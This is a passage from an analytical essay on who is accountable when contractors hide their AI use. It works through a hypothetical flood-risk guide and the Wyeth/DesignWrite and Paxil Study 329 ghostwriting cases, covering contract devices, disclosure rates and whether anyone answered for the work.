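# Accountability for undisclosed AI use in contractor chains: lessons from pharmaceutical ghostwriting and outsourced research

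## How responsibility and disclosure get lost between contractors

A contractor chain is a series of contracts through which work passes from the person who does it to the person who relies on it. Governments, publishers, law firms and drug companies all buy work this way. The end client, the organisation at the top of the chain, commissions the work and publishes or uses it, often without meeting the people who did it. Some of those people now use generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) for part of the job, and the end client may never find out. If the work turns out to be wrong, each firm in the chain can blame the next one down.

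Medicine faced a version of this problem earlier. Drug companies paid outside firms to write journal articles that professors then signed, as Wyeth did with DesignWrite for articles on hormone therapy. They also hired firms to run clinical trials and did not check the results closely. Journals, courts and regulators responded with rules on authorship, contracts and inspection, which have been in place long enough to judge whether they work.

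### A chain of four parties and a chatbot

Suppose a city council hires a consulting firm to write a guide to flood risk. The firm, the main contractor, buys the chapter on past research from a small research agency, which pays a freelancer by the page to write it. The freelancer has a chatbot write most of the chapter, including two references to studies that do not exist.

| Party | What it knows | What it promises | What it can check |
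|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | Which passages the chatbot wrote | To the agency: a finished chapter by Friday | Everything, by looking up each reference |
| Research agency (subcontractor) | That the chapter came quickly and reads well | To the consulting firm: competent research | The text, plus any notes the freelancer hands over |
| Consulting firm (main contractor) | That the agency delivered | To the council: an accurate guide under the firm's own name | The text |
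| City council (end client) | The consulting firm's name | To residents: advice they can rely on | The text |
| AI provider | That an account holder sent some requests | To the freelancer: whatever its standard terms contain | Its own logs, without knowing what the text is for |

Each party further up this chain knows less about the work but makes bigger promises about it. Anyone can look up a reference, but each party has some reason to think the one below already did.

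The freelancer may also stay silent without meaning to hide anything, assuming that the council can tell. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100 more, along with 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work, and nearly two-thirds believed that clients could spot it most of the time just by looking at the product. The clients were much less sure. They rated their own ability to detect AI at 3.11 on a five-point scale, and the freelance platforms gave them no tool to detect it.

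### What a contract can and cannot carry

Each link in the chain is a separate contract, and a contract normally binds only the two parties who made it. Under this doctrine, called privity, an outsider can neither enforce a contract nor incur liability under it, as the Hong Kong Law Reform Commission explained in *Privity of Contract* (2005). The council therefore cannot sue on a promise that the freelancer made to the agency, and nothing it negotiated with the consulting firm puts a duty on the freelancer. The US federal procurement rule *Postaward subcontractor conferences* requires purchasing officials to recognise that the government has no contract with subcontractors, and bars them from acting in ways that alter subcontracts.

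Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, English law now lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows it, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes in *Privity of contract and third parties*. The agency's contract with the freelancer could therefore name the council as entitled to enforce a promise to disclose AI use, but neither the agency nor the freelancer has much reason to include that term.

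Short of that, buyers rely on three devices. The first is a warranty, a contractual promise that something is true, such as that no AI system wrote any part of the work. If the promise is false, the buyer can claim damages, but the consulting firm can make it without knowing whether it is true. A warranty shifts the cost of a falsehood to the firm, and it produces information only if the firm is worried enough to ask questions. It is also worth no more than the firm can pay, and the firm's insurance may not cover the damages. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, with no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover.

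A flow-down clause requires a contractor to impose the same duty on its own subcontractors. This gets around privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only its parties, by repeating the duty in each contract. The council's disclosure rule, for example, reappears in the consulting firm's contract with the agency and in the agency's contract with the freelancer. An audit right lets a party inspect the records and working methods of another party further down the chain. Unlike a flow-down clause, it lets the buyer discover something that nobody below has disclosed.

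The UK's General Data Protection Regulation already combines most of this for personal data. Under its chapter *Controller and processor*, an outside firm that handles personal data for an organisation needs written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. The firm must bind the subcontractor to the same data protection duties, and it must allow audits and inspections. If the subcontractor fails to meet those duties, the firm remains "fully liable", so the organisation never has to pursue the subcontractor.

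Contract terms on AI extend less far down the chain. In early 2026 the US General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for contracts that supply AI capabilities. It would have required contractors to disclose every AI system used in performing the contract within 30 days of award, and to answer for their AI providers' compliance. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *GSA's New AI Clause* that a 200-person company would be vouching for an AI provider with which it has only a non-negotiable click-through agreement. A flow-down clause works only if the next company in the chain accepts it, and AI providers may not.

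GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it applies only when the government is buying AI. It excludes tools that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, and it flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Where the clause applies, its duties are fairly demanding. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), lists attestations from subcontractors, documented vetting and notice of a material violation within 72 hours. But the clause would not normally cover a consultant who has a chatbot draft a report for an agency.

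### Three separate failures

Sometimes nobody discloses AI use. In the interviews by Hwang and colleagues, the most common practice, described by 16 of the 41 freelancers, was to mention AI only if the client asked. In the later surveys, 25.9% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used it, but 8.6% of workers said they would. Banning AI can make disclosure less likely. Workers shown a policy that prohibited AI often took it as a reason to keep quiet about any use, since disclosing it would confirm the misconduct, while clients expected to hear of violations. A strict no-AI warranty may therefore give the client less information than a permissive rule would.

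*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found in two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, that people did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text but still did not publicly declare AI authorship. Their silence therefore did not come from thinking they had written the text themselves.

In other chains, someone discloses the AI use but the next party doesn't pass it on. The freelancer tells the agency, but the agency is charging for a researcher's time and sees no advantage in telling the consulting firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same habit among companies that build AI systems, where one member of the supply chain keeps knowledge of risks to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and the user who is supposed to manage those risks never learns of them.

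The last failure is that nobody has to answer for the outcome, even after full disclosure. When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to work out who did what and who should take the blame, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, where separate teams build separate modules on top of other companies' code. According to the scholarship reviewed in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), contributors to such systems tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that each company behind an AI hiring tool can claim to comply with the law while the assembled system discriminates.

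In the flood guide case, the freelancer could say that everyone in the trade uses chatbots, and the agency could say that it sold a draft. The consulting firm could say that the references were the agency's job, and the council could say that it relied on experts. All four could give the same answers even if the guide had a disclosure notice on page one.

### The arithmetic of passing it on

Information about a freelancer's AI use reaches the council through three handoffs, from the freelancer to the agency, then to the consulting firm, then to the council. If each party that knows about the AI use passes the information on 70% of the time, the council finds out about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). At the same rate, a freelancer required to tell the council directly would do so 70% of the time. To match that through the chain, each party would have to pass the information on about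 89% of the time.

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that whether one party speaks up is independent of whether the others do. Real chains probably break that assumption. If one cause, such as a client known to cancel contracts over AI, silences every party on the same 30 jobs in every 100, the council still hears about the other 70. If each party fails to speak up on different jobs, the failures affect 90 of the 100 and the council hears about only 10. The figure of 34 is between those extremes, and shared causes would raise it.

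The assumed 7 in 10 is also generous for the first handoff, since only 8.6% of freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that they would volunteer the information. With that rate for the first handoff and 7 in 10 for the other two, the council would be told in about 4 cases out of 100. A duty to tell the council directly would raise that to about 9 if freelancers were no more likely to disclose. Shortening the route therefore prevents losses at the later handoffs but does little about freelancers who don't disclose in the first place.

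Asking about AI use looks more promising, since only 3 of the 41 interviewed freelancers said they would not disclose at all. But those freelancers were describing clients they dealt with directly. In a chain with three handoffs, each contractor has to pass the question down before the answer can be passed back up. If each handoff succeeds 7 times in 10 in each direction, and we again assume the handoffs are independent, the client gets an answer about 12 times in 100.

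### Five questions for every case

Accountability requires more than disclosure. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a client. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why. The forum may question and judge that explanation, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is bad. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

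Four of the five questions below adapt that definition to a contractor chain. The fifth is about the work itself, because readers can keep relying on a bad document long after its maker has paid a fine.

1. Was the use disclosed? Yes, if the end client learned before relying on the work that an AI system produced part of it, and which part. In the medical cases the same test applies to a hidden writer or an outside research firm. Where the work is public, its readers must be able to learn this too. Discovery by a journalist does not count, and neither does a general notice that staff may use AI.
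2. Does a named party answer? Yes, if an identifiable person or firm has a duty to explain the work and cannot get out of it by pointing down the chain.
3. Can outsiders check? Yes, if someone who did not produce the work has a right to see the records, and the records exist: drafts, raw data, invoices, prompts.
4. Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? Yes, if the fine, the lost contract or the damaged reputation fell on people with the power to stop the failure. Dismissing a freelancer whose deadline left no time for checking is a partial yes at best.
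5. Was the record corrected? Yes, if the publisher withdrew, corrected or marked the faulty work in the place where readers find it.

The second and fourth questions can conflict. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account or make the person at the top take all the blame, which are both simple for an outsider to do. It can also judge each person by what they did, which is fairer but much harder to do from outside. The data protection rule of full liability takes the simpler approach and leaves the first contractor to recover its losses from the firm below.

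### Ghostwriters and chatbots

A ghost author did enough of the work to count as an author but is not named as one, while a guest author is named but did too little to deserve it. Undisclosed AI use looks a lot like the two combined, with a hidden producer behind the text and readers trusting it because of the credible name attached. For this reason, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026), an essay on academic publishing, treats concealed AI writing as a form of ghost authorship.

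When editors find a ghost author, guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics suggests adding the missing name to the author list. This does not work for a chatbot because, according to the American Medical Writers Association's *Ethical AI in Medical Writing*, an AI system cannot approve a final manuscript, respond to questions about the data or be accountable for what is published. A human ghostwriter can do all of this, and a court can call one to testify about who ordered the article, who changed the draft and what the professor contributed. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a log of the requests and outputs, which is available only if somebody saved it.

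One can overstate the contrast. Levy (2025), writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, points out that much medical research is so collaborative that often no human can be accountable for it either. That is a fair objection to treating a human name as a guarantee. It is a weaker reason to treat the two cases as equivalent, since each member of a large research team can still be questioned about a part of the work.

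Ghostwriting and hidden AI use also differ in where the concealment starts. Companies usually planned ghostwriting from the top, choosing the topic, hiring the writers and recruiting the professors, which left contracts and invoices behind. Hidden AI use often starts with one worker facing a deadline, as seems to have happened among the contractors in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI contractors were reportedly fired for using AI to train ChatGPT*. Employers know this can happen. Thibault (2026), in *Contractors worry about 'shadow AI' use by employees*, reported a survey by the law firm Jones Walker on construction workers who put company information into AI tools that their employers had not approved.

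The client at the top of the chain still contributes to undisclosed AI use, because it sets the prices and deadlines. Several of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed read a large, rushed, badly paid order as tacit permission to use AI. One took 500 spreadsheet tasks due by the following Wednesday as "a clear green light". A client that buys work on those terms has not planned any deception, and may be surprised to learn how the work was done. Penalties aimed at the client suit deception that the client planned. Here they would help only if they led the client to change what it pays for or to check how the work is done.

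## Wyeth, DesignWrite and the hormone therapy articles

The American drug company Wyeth sold Premarin, an oestrogen pill for women going through menopause, and Prempro, which added a second hormone, a progestin. By 2001 these drugs brought in nearly $2 billion a year. To support the drugs, Wyeth hired DesignWrite, a medical communication company in Princeton, New Jersey, to plan, write and place journal articles that professors signed.

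Many of the articles played down the risk of breast cancer, or suggested that hormones might protect the heart, memory or skin. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large US government trial, found that hormone therapy did not prevent heart disease and raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke.

Wyeth was the end client, like the city council in the flood example, but it knew more about the work than anyone. The journal editors and the doctors who read the articles were left uninformed.

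### From marketing plan to journal

Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010), which analyzes about 1,500 documents that surfaced in lawsuits against Wyeth. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a researcher at Georgetown University, first saw the documents as a paid expert witness for the women suing the company. She disclosed this and said that nobody had paid her for the article. Anyone can check her quotations, since the documents are public. Her selection is harder to check, because thousands of other papers were still under seal and some of her evidence came from an unpublished manuscript by one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. The documents are good evidence of how particular articles came about, but much weaker evidence of how common the practice was.

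Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on publications. In 2002 management asked its publication committee for at least one positive study a month. At a planning meeting in June 2000, staff proposed the Australian hormone researcher John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The writer's assignment form then listed points to cover, including why progestins might not be responsible for cancers in women on hormone therapy. Eden's 2003 article concluded that the population studies were inconsistent and that laboratory work had not implicated progestin.

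According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Researcher who regretted ghost-written HRT review has more regrets* (2010), Wyeth came up with the title of Eden's paper, and DesignWrite paid a freelance science writer $3,000 for an 11-page outline. Wyeth's marketing department examined the outline before Eden received it.

DesignWrite set out the normal sequence in a 1996 proposal to Wyeth. Fugh-Berman excerpted the proposal in *Ghostwriting 101*, written for the blog of the journal *PLoS Medicine*.

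| Step | Who does it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Review of the outline | Wyeth | 2 weeks |
| First draft | DesignWrite | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Review of the first draft | Wyeth | 2 weeks |
| Second draft, with Wyeth's changes | DesignWrite | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Review of the second draft | The named author | 2 weeks |
| Third draft | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Help with submission to the journal | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
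| Replies to the journal's reviewers | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |

On this schedule, the text would have been in progress for 12 to 17 weeks before the professor saw any of it, and the professor would then have had two weeks to respond. In a 1999 email to Wyeth, a DesignWrite vice president described the recruiting step as finding an expert "to lend his/her name as author".

Practice did not always follow the plan. Wyeth told the Senate Finance Committee, whose minority staff published *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature* (2010), that authors had commented on the outlines of two of three articles the committee asked about. The third article's authors seem to have become involved at the first draft. Even so, an outline from DesignWrite already contained the argument.

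DesignWrite also handled correspondence with the journals. When a reviewer apparently objected to studies that one paper relied on, the reply was that a review was "not the appropriate place to criticize the methodologic flaws of published papers". The reply to another reviewer comment, on a sentence about the lack of a definite causal link between oestrogen therapy and breast cancer, was that the suggested change was unjustified. Peer reviewers normally assume they are arguing with an author who can be persuaded, but here they were partly arguing with a contractor whose client had chosen the message.

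### Prices and volume

In 1996 DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article, and it later raised the price to $25,000. A review article weighs existing research and recommends what doctors should do, which makes it useful to a company whose own trial results are limited or unfavorable. Wyeth also paid $25,000 each for four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro. Wyeth later told the Senate committee that it had not allocated payments to individual articles, which appears to conflict with DesignWrite's per-article prices.

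DesignWrite counted over 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters from its work for Wyeth between 1997 and 2003. Counts vary with the definition. A *New York Times* story, published in the Star-Bulletin as *Ghostwriters paid by Wyeth aided its drugs* (2009), reported that ghostwriters played a major role in 26 papers across 18 journals. Wyeth acknowledged that DesignWrite had given outside academics "publication support" on 44 review articles.

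The largest mailing was a journal supplement, a separately bound issue that carries a journal's name and usually has a commercial sponsor. It came from a meeting on breast health that Wyeth and DesignWrite held in Philadelphia in April 2001. The two companies chose the speakers, assigned the topics and supplied the reading, and DesignWrite then drafted articles from the speakers' slides. Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and the accreditation that let doctors earn continuing education credit by passing a test on the supplement. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, and Wyeth bought 1,500 more copies for its sales force.

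The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, which received $25,000 per article. A careful reader could therefore have learned who paid for the supplement but not who wrote it. In *Outing Wyeth and Their Hired Ghosts*, Margaret Winker, an editor at *PLoS Medicine*, objected to the word "unrestricted" because DesignWrite had managed the drafts and had answered reviewers with help from Wyeth's marketing department.

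### The professors did not all behave alike

In July 2003, Gloria Bachmann, a professor of obstetrics in New Jersey, received a 14-page outline for an article on hot flashes, in which DesignWrite had listed the author as "TBD". She replied that the outline was "excellent as written", and two months later she returned the first draft with one correction. The article appeared in 2005, almost word for word as DesignWrite had drafted it. Bachmann told the *Times* that the emails left out her contributions by telephone and in meetings, and that the article reflected her own view.

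Sandra Leiblum, Bachmann's co-author on another review, was more demanding. She asked DesignWrite whether she would be more of an editor than a writer. Karen Mittleman, who supervised the firm's writers, had told her that "we become your postdocs", referring to the junior researchers who do much of a professor's work. Leiblum then reported "many factual errors" in the material and complained that it overstated the role of hormones in sexuality after menopause. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her numerous changes.

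A third author insisted on adding material, and DesignWrite warned its writer that the additions would probably have to stay. The same author later tried, without success, to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. The published article hid the writer even though this guest author wanted to share the credit, contrary to the usual suspicion that guest authors want it for themselves.

Leiblum's case shows that a professor could stop a bad draft, but the process did not require professors to try. Bachmann made one correction and Leiblum made a long list of them, and both articles were published. A doctor reading the two could not have told which author had checked the text more carefully.

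### Who owned the draft

In October 1999 Wyeth's Gerald Burr answered a question about whether the company could reuse papers it had commissioned. "You can't just put another name on the article", he wrote, but new authors could take Karen Mittleman's draft from before the first author changed it, modify it and publish it under their own names. He compared this to how he and his colleagues had plagiarised college papers. "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication," he wrote, and he supplied five drafts. He also asked that Mittleman be told, so that she could warn them if the plan would anger any of the American authors.

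Clients ordinarily own the drafts they commission. The city council would own its flood guide, but it would publish the guide under its own name and answer complaints about it. Wyeth's ownership let it decide what a draft argued, who would be offered it and whether to reuse it. Responsibility began only when a professor signed, and it fell on that professor, who might not know that another version was going to someone else. If the plan had gone ahead, doctors could have read two articles based on one company draft and counted them as two independent opinions. The email is evidence of the plan, but not of any particular article that resulted.

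### How the documents came out

More than 14,000 plaintiffs eventually brought claims that Prempro had contributed to their breast cancer. Their lawyers obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. James Szaller, a Cleveland lawyer, spent four years going through the ghostwriting material. Plaintiffs' lawyers had already shown some of these papers at trial, according to an Associated Press report in Pharmaceutical Processing World, *Judge Orders Wyeth Papers Unsealed* (2009), but the files remained under seal.

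*PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* then joined the case solely to request the documents. The journal's chief editor, Virginia Barbour, argued that ghostwriting "gives corporate research a veneer of independence and credibility". Judge William Wilson, in Little Rock, Arkansas, granted the request on 24 July 2009. The PLOS page *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive* records that some 1,500 documents became public a week later. They are now in a searchable archive at the University of California, San Francisco.

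That November, Pfizer, which had just bought Wyeth, decided not to contest the release of up to 300,000 more documents in Florida, as PLOS reported in *Further developments relating to Prempro and Wyeth documents* (2009). Florida law does not let documents stay sealed if they may conceal a "public hazard".

Legal discovery served as an audit after the fact, with more power than most contracts allow. Lawyers read private emails, price lists and drafts, and Mittleman had to explain the process under oath. No journal had that kind of access. But the articles began appearing in 1998, and the archive opened only in 2009, seven years after the Women's Health Initiative had changed doctors' minds about the drugs for other reasons. The audit also happened only because a great many women had fallen ill. Leemon McHenry, a medical ethicist, told Callaway in *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry*,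 "Nobody finds out about this at all until there's been some major damage". Ghostwritten articles about a harmless but useless drug would probably never face such an audit.

### Was it only editorial assistance?

DesignWrite, Wyeth and several authors gave much the same defence. DesignWrite told Maclean's, for *The murky world of academic ghostwriting*, that it was normal and ethical for physicians to have substantial help with drafting. If the physician controlled and approved the final product, it said, "the exact amount of assistance provided is not an issue". Pfizer said, in a statement quoted by iMediaEthics in *Ghostwriters for Drug Company behind Dozens of Journal Articles?*, that independent experts had reviewed the articles for the journals and that Fugh-Berman had not established any inaccuracies in them. Thomas Stossel, a physician in Boston, told Callaway that medical writers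 help academics much as speechwriters help politicians.

This is partly true. Leiblum did control her article, and Bachmann and Eden say they controlled theirs. It's also plausible that Wyeth mostly looked for professors who already agreed with it. In *Researcher regrets ghostwritten hormone therapy review* (2009), Eden told the Center for Health Journalism that the first draft had drawn on his earlier papers and talks, and that he stood by the conclusions. Many respectable doctors shared his views before 2002.

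The documents are hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence. At a 2002 meeting, the planners were willing to let an author shorten a paper on bone loss as long as it kept its message that hormones were the most cost-effective therapy. When another author submitted a manuscript to a journal without going through DesignWrite, the firm sent him an updated draft to work from. So the authors had a veto, but the company kept trying to influence what they vetoed. Journals also ask more of an author than approving the finished text.

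DesignWrite's own prices are the strongest evidence that the term "editorial assistance" misled readers about its work. In a 2003 proposal, the firm charged $10,000 to edit a manuscript that the author or another agency had written. It charged its client $25,000 to produce Bachmann's review, and the published acknowledgements thanked its writers for "editorial assistance" without naming their employer.

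Whether the articles were inaccurate is more debatable. A ghostwritten article of 2000 by the cardiologist Lori Mosca cited the "remarkable consistency" of population studies that favoured oestrogen for the heart, but also admitted that randomised trials had not confirmed the benefit. Neither statement is false. But a reader who knew that the manufacturer had commissioned the review would have been more cautious and asked how the evidence had been chosen, even without finding an error. Nobody has measured how many prescriptions the articles produced. Fugh-Berman thinks that they "almost certainly contributed" to the use of hormones by millions of women who had no medical need for them, which is a reasonable inference but has not been proven.

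### What happened to everyone

Wyeth paid damages for failing to warn women about breast cancer, not for ghostwriting. In Donna Scroggin's case, a jury awarded $2.7 million in compensation, plus $19.36 million in punitive damages against Wyeth (*In re Prempro Products Liability Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2008). Judge Wilson, who unsealed the documents a year later, struck out the punitive award. Bexis (2008), on a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, quoted his remark that ghostwriting was common in the industry and his finding that "there is no evidence that this practice is inappropriate".

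In *In re Prempro* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit called the ghostwriting "lawful, though questionable", upheld the compensation award against Wyeth and ordered a new trial on punitive damages. The Nevada Supreme Court upheld a $58 million judgment for three women against Wyeth, which the trial judge had cut from $134 million, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Court OKs $58 million judgment*. By August 2009, however, 23 of the 31 cases set for trial had ended in Wyeth's favour, and the company had settled with five plaintiffs.

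Wyeth changed its rules in a policy dated 4 May 2006, which asked authors to acknowledge Wyeth's funding, its part in preparing the publication and the help of professional writers. The policy came two days after Mittleman gave a deposition in the litigation, too soon for her testimony to have prompted it, though the lawsuits as a whole may have. The Senate staff asked who had made sure that authors complied, and received no answer. Pfizer's later policy is stronger because authors must acknowledge the rules in writing, and if they refuse, the matter goes to the legal department.

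DesignWrite seems to have faced few consequences. The women sued the manufacturers, so the judgments did not apply to it. Rosie Lynch, who wrote the 1999 email about experts lending their names, was DesignWrite's chief executive by 2011. In *McGill clears professor of academic fraud*, she told The McGill Daily that the firm's help to authors had been common practice in the industry.

Barbara Sherwin, a psychology professor at McGill University in Montreal, signed a 2000 article on treatments for memory loss. Mittleman testified that a DesignWrite writer wrote it. Sherwin told Maclean's that the work was her own, that Mittleman had only typed and formatted her notes, and that she had believed Mittleman worked for the journal. She also said Mittleman had declined her offer of credit. But the Center for Health Journalism, in *Full Disclosure* (2011), found archive records of several DesignWrite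 writers and editors working with Sherwin, who denied any later collaboration.

*Mining the ghostwriting documents results in university investigation*, published by PLOS, reports that a *Toronto Star* reporter had found her name in the archive within days of its opening. McGill opened an inquiry, which cleared her of ghostwriting and of an improper relationship with a drug company. The university reprimanded her for not acknowledging the help she had received, but never published its findings, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed Mittleman's testimony. Washington University in St. Louis reached a similar result in an unrelated case that it described to the Senate committee. It decided that its professor had "liberally edited the draft", but that leaving out the writer had violated the spirit of its policy. Both universities mainly asked whether the professor had done enough of the work,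 and treated the failure to credit the writer as a breach of etiquette.

The articles themselves faced the fewest consequences. Elsevier, which publishes the journal that carried Eden's paper, opened an investigation in December 2008. In its November 2009 ruling, the appeals court wrote of the same paper that "the true author was a technical writing company", but five months later the journal told Eden that it was satisfied the paper was not ghostwritten and would take no further action. In February 2010, *Pfizer's Ghostiwritten Journal Articles*, published by Scoop, pointed out that the Wyeth papers in the US National Library of Medicine's database had not been retracted. Winker's 2014 account of the affair cited stricter journal policies but mentioned no correction or retraction of any of the articles. A doctor who found one of them in a database would have had to know about a separate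 archive in San Francisco to learn how it was written.

### The five questions

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | No | Wyeth knew everything, but readers had at most a vague acknowledgement or the name of a grant |
| Does a named party answer? | In form only | Professors had signed, but Eden and Sherwin could say that DesignWrite had misled them, and DesignWrite could say that the authors had control |
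| Can outsiders check? | Only after a lawsuit | The records existed in unusual detail, but it took injured patients and a court order to open them |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Mostly no | Wyeth paid for its failure to warn, while DesignWrite kept its business and the clearest personal sanction was one professor's reprimand |
| Was the record corrected? | No | The one journal known to have investigated left the article as it was |

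## Paxil Study 329 and the settlement with GlaxoSmithKline

Most of the articles that DesignWrite produced for Wyeth were reviews, in which readers can object to the emphasis but will seldom catch a wrong number. Study 329 was a clinical trial with a written plan and recorded results, so outsiders could eventually compare the company's findings with what doctors had read. SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, paid for the trial to test its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain, in teenagers.

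A 2001 journal article on Study 329 called Paxil effective. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and paid $3 billion to resolve that charge and other claims. The journal has never retracted the article.

### What the trial measured

A group of academics led by Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, proposed the study and persuaded the company to pay for it, according to *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008). McHenry, the ethicist who also commented on the Wyeth case, and Jureidini, a psychiatrist, read about 10,000 pages of internal documents from a lawsuit against the company. Baum Hedlund, a law firm with cases over Paxil, got the documents released and paid the two men to analyse them. They disclosed the payment, and anyone can check their quotations against the documents.

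The trial enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with major depression. They took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. Wikipedia's *Study 329* lists ten centres in the United States and two in Canada. The trial was double-blind, meaning neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking.

A trial's protocol names in advance the measures, called primary outcomes, that will decide whether the drug works. Study 329 had two, both based on the Hamilton scale, which scores the severity of depression. One was the average change in score, and the other was the share of teenagers who "responded", meaning they finished below 8 or lost half of their starting score. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either. Jureidini and a colleague pointed this out to the journal in a 2003 letter. The blogger 1boringoldman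 quotes the letter in *the lesson of Study 329*.

GSK does not dispute it. In July 2026 the company's French website still described the benefit on the primary outcomes as "modest" and not statistically significant, according to Healy (2026), in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable*. The company draws its support from six secondary measures, four of which favoured the drug, with p-values between 0.003 and 0.049. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing.)

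The disagreement is over which secondary measures count. George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and publisher over the article. In *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, Murgatroyd (2025) alleges that paroxetine failed on all six of the protocol's secondary measures. On his account, two of the four successful measures were added before the company learned which patients had taken which pill, and two afterwards. He says the four made up 15% of all the measures analysed.

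That would put the total at about 27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a useless drug would pass one or two of 27 tests by chance. Four is more than that, but the measures rate depression in the same patients, so false positives tend to occur together. A measure that someone adds after seeing the results is also very weak evidence.

Doshi (2015) reported in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* that in 2002 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called Study 329 "a failed trial" because neither paroxetine nor imipramine beat placebo. Since imipramine also failed, the trial may have been unable to detect an antidepressant's effect, so on its own it is weak evidence against paroxetine and no evidence for it. The company ran two more trials in young people, Studies 377 and 701, which also failed, and it gave up on winning approval for this age group.

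### Six drafts for $17,250

In October 1998 the company's medical affairs team wrote a position paper on what to do with the results. The team wanted to manage their release "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". Murgatroyd's complaint quotes another line from the company's files that called it "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the drug had not been shown to work. The team planned to publish the positive data from Study 329 as a conference abstract and then produce a full article.

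In April 1998 Scientific Therapeutics Information (STI), a medical communication company in New Jersey, had already offered to supply the whole manuscript for $17,250, somewhat less than DesignWrite charged Wyeth. The price covered writing up to six drafts, editing, artwork, and dealings with the authors and the journal. Only the sponsor would review the first draft. Keller, as primary author, would join for the second and two more people for the third, and all the listed authors would see the fourth "for comment". Adding reviewers earlier would have cost the sponsor more. In practice the authors began sending changes after the first draft and were still doing so at the eleventh.

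Sally Laden, an associate editorial director at STI, wrote the first draft, dated 18 December 1998. She worked from a synopsis because the company's clinical report was more than 1,400 pages long. The title page listed her as having prepared the manuscript for James McCafferty, a SmithKline Beecham employee, but someone removed that line before submission. The published article thanked Laden for "editorial assistance" and did not mention STI.

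The witnesses later disagreed under oath about who had written the draft. Neal Ryan, the second author, said that Keller had. Keller said that the draft came from his ideas and that Laden's part was "typing the words", similar to how Barbara Sherwin later described Karen Mittleman's work at DesignWrite. Laden testified that she had written it alone and had not spoken to Keller until it was finished. McCafferty and the third author, Michael Strober, supported her account. A letter that Keller sent her in February 1999 also supports it. He praised "a superb job" and enclosed what he called rather minor changes from himself and two colleagues.

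The most damaging change had happened by then. McHenry and Jureidini traced how the main outcomes moved between versions.

| Version | How the main outcomes appeared |
|---|---|
| Company's clinical report, November 1998 | Two primary outcomes, clearly defined |
| Laden's first draft, December 1998 | Eight "primary" outcomes, four of them favouring paroxetine |
| Later drafts, after a company statistician objected | The same eight, relabelled "Depression Related" |
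| Published article, July 2001 | The two primary outcomes, back after peer review, but worded so that one looked positive |

Laden said the eight outcomes might have been her interpretation of the data. When asked again, she said she did not know why she had written eight. She denied that the company had told her "to put lipstick on that pig". McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who was responsible for the change, or for the later wording that made a failed outcome look successful.

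The strongest recorded objections came from inside the company. Rosemary Oakes, the statistician, warned that the eight outcomes would mislead readers. McCafferty complained that the draft played down serious adverse events and wrote an extra paragraph about them. Just before publication someone, apparently also at the company, changed his paragraph in a way that made the drug look safer. The professors were less able to object. Murgatroyd says Ryan testified that none of the psychiatrists had seen the raw data, although all had certified to the journal that they had access to it.

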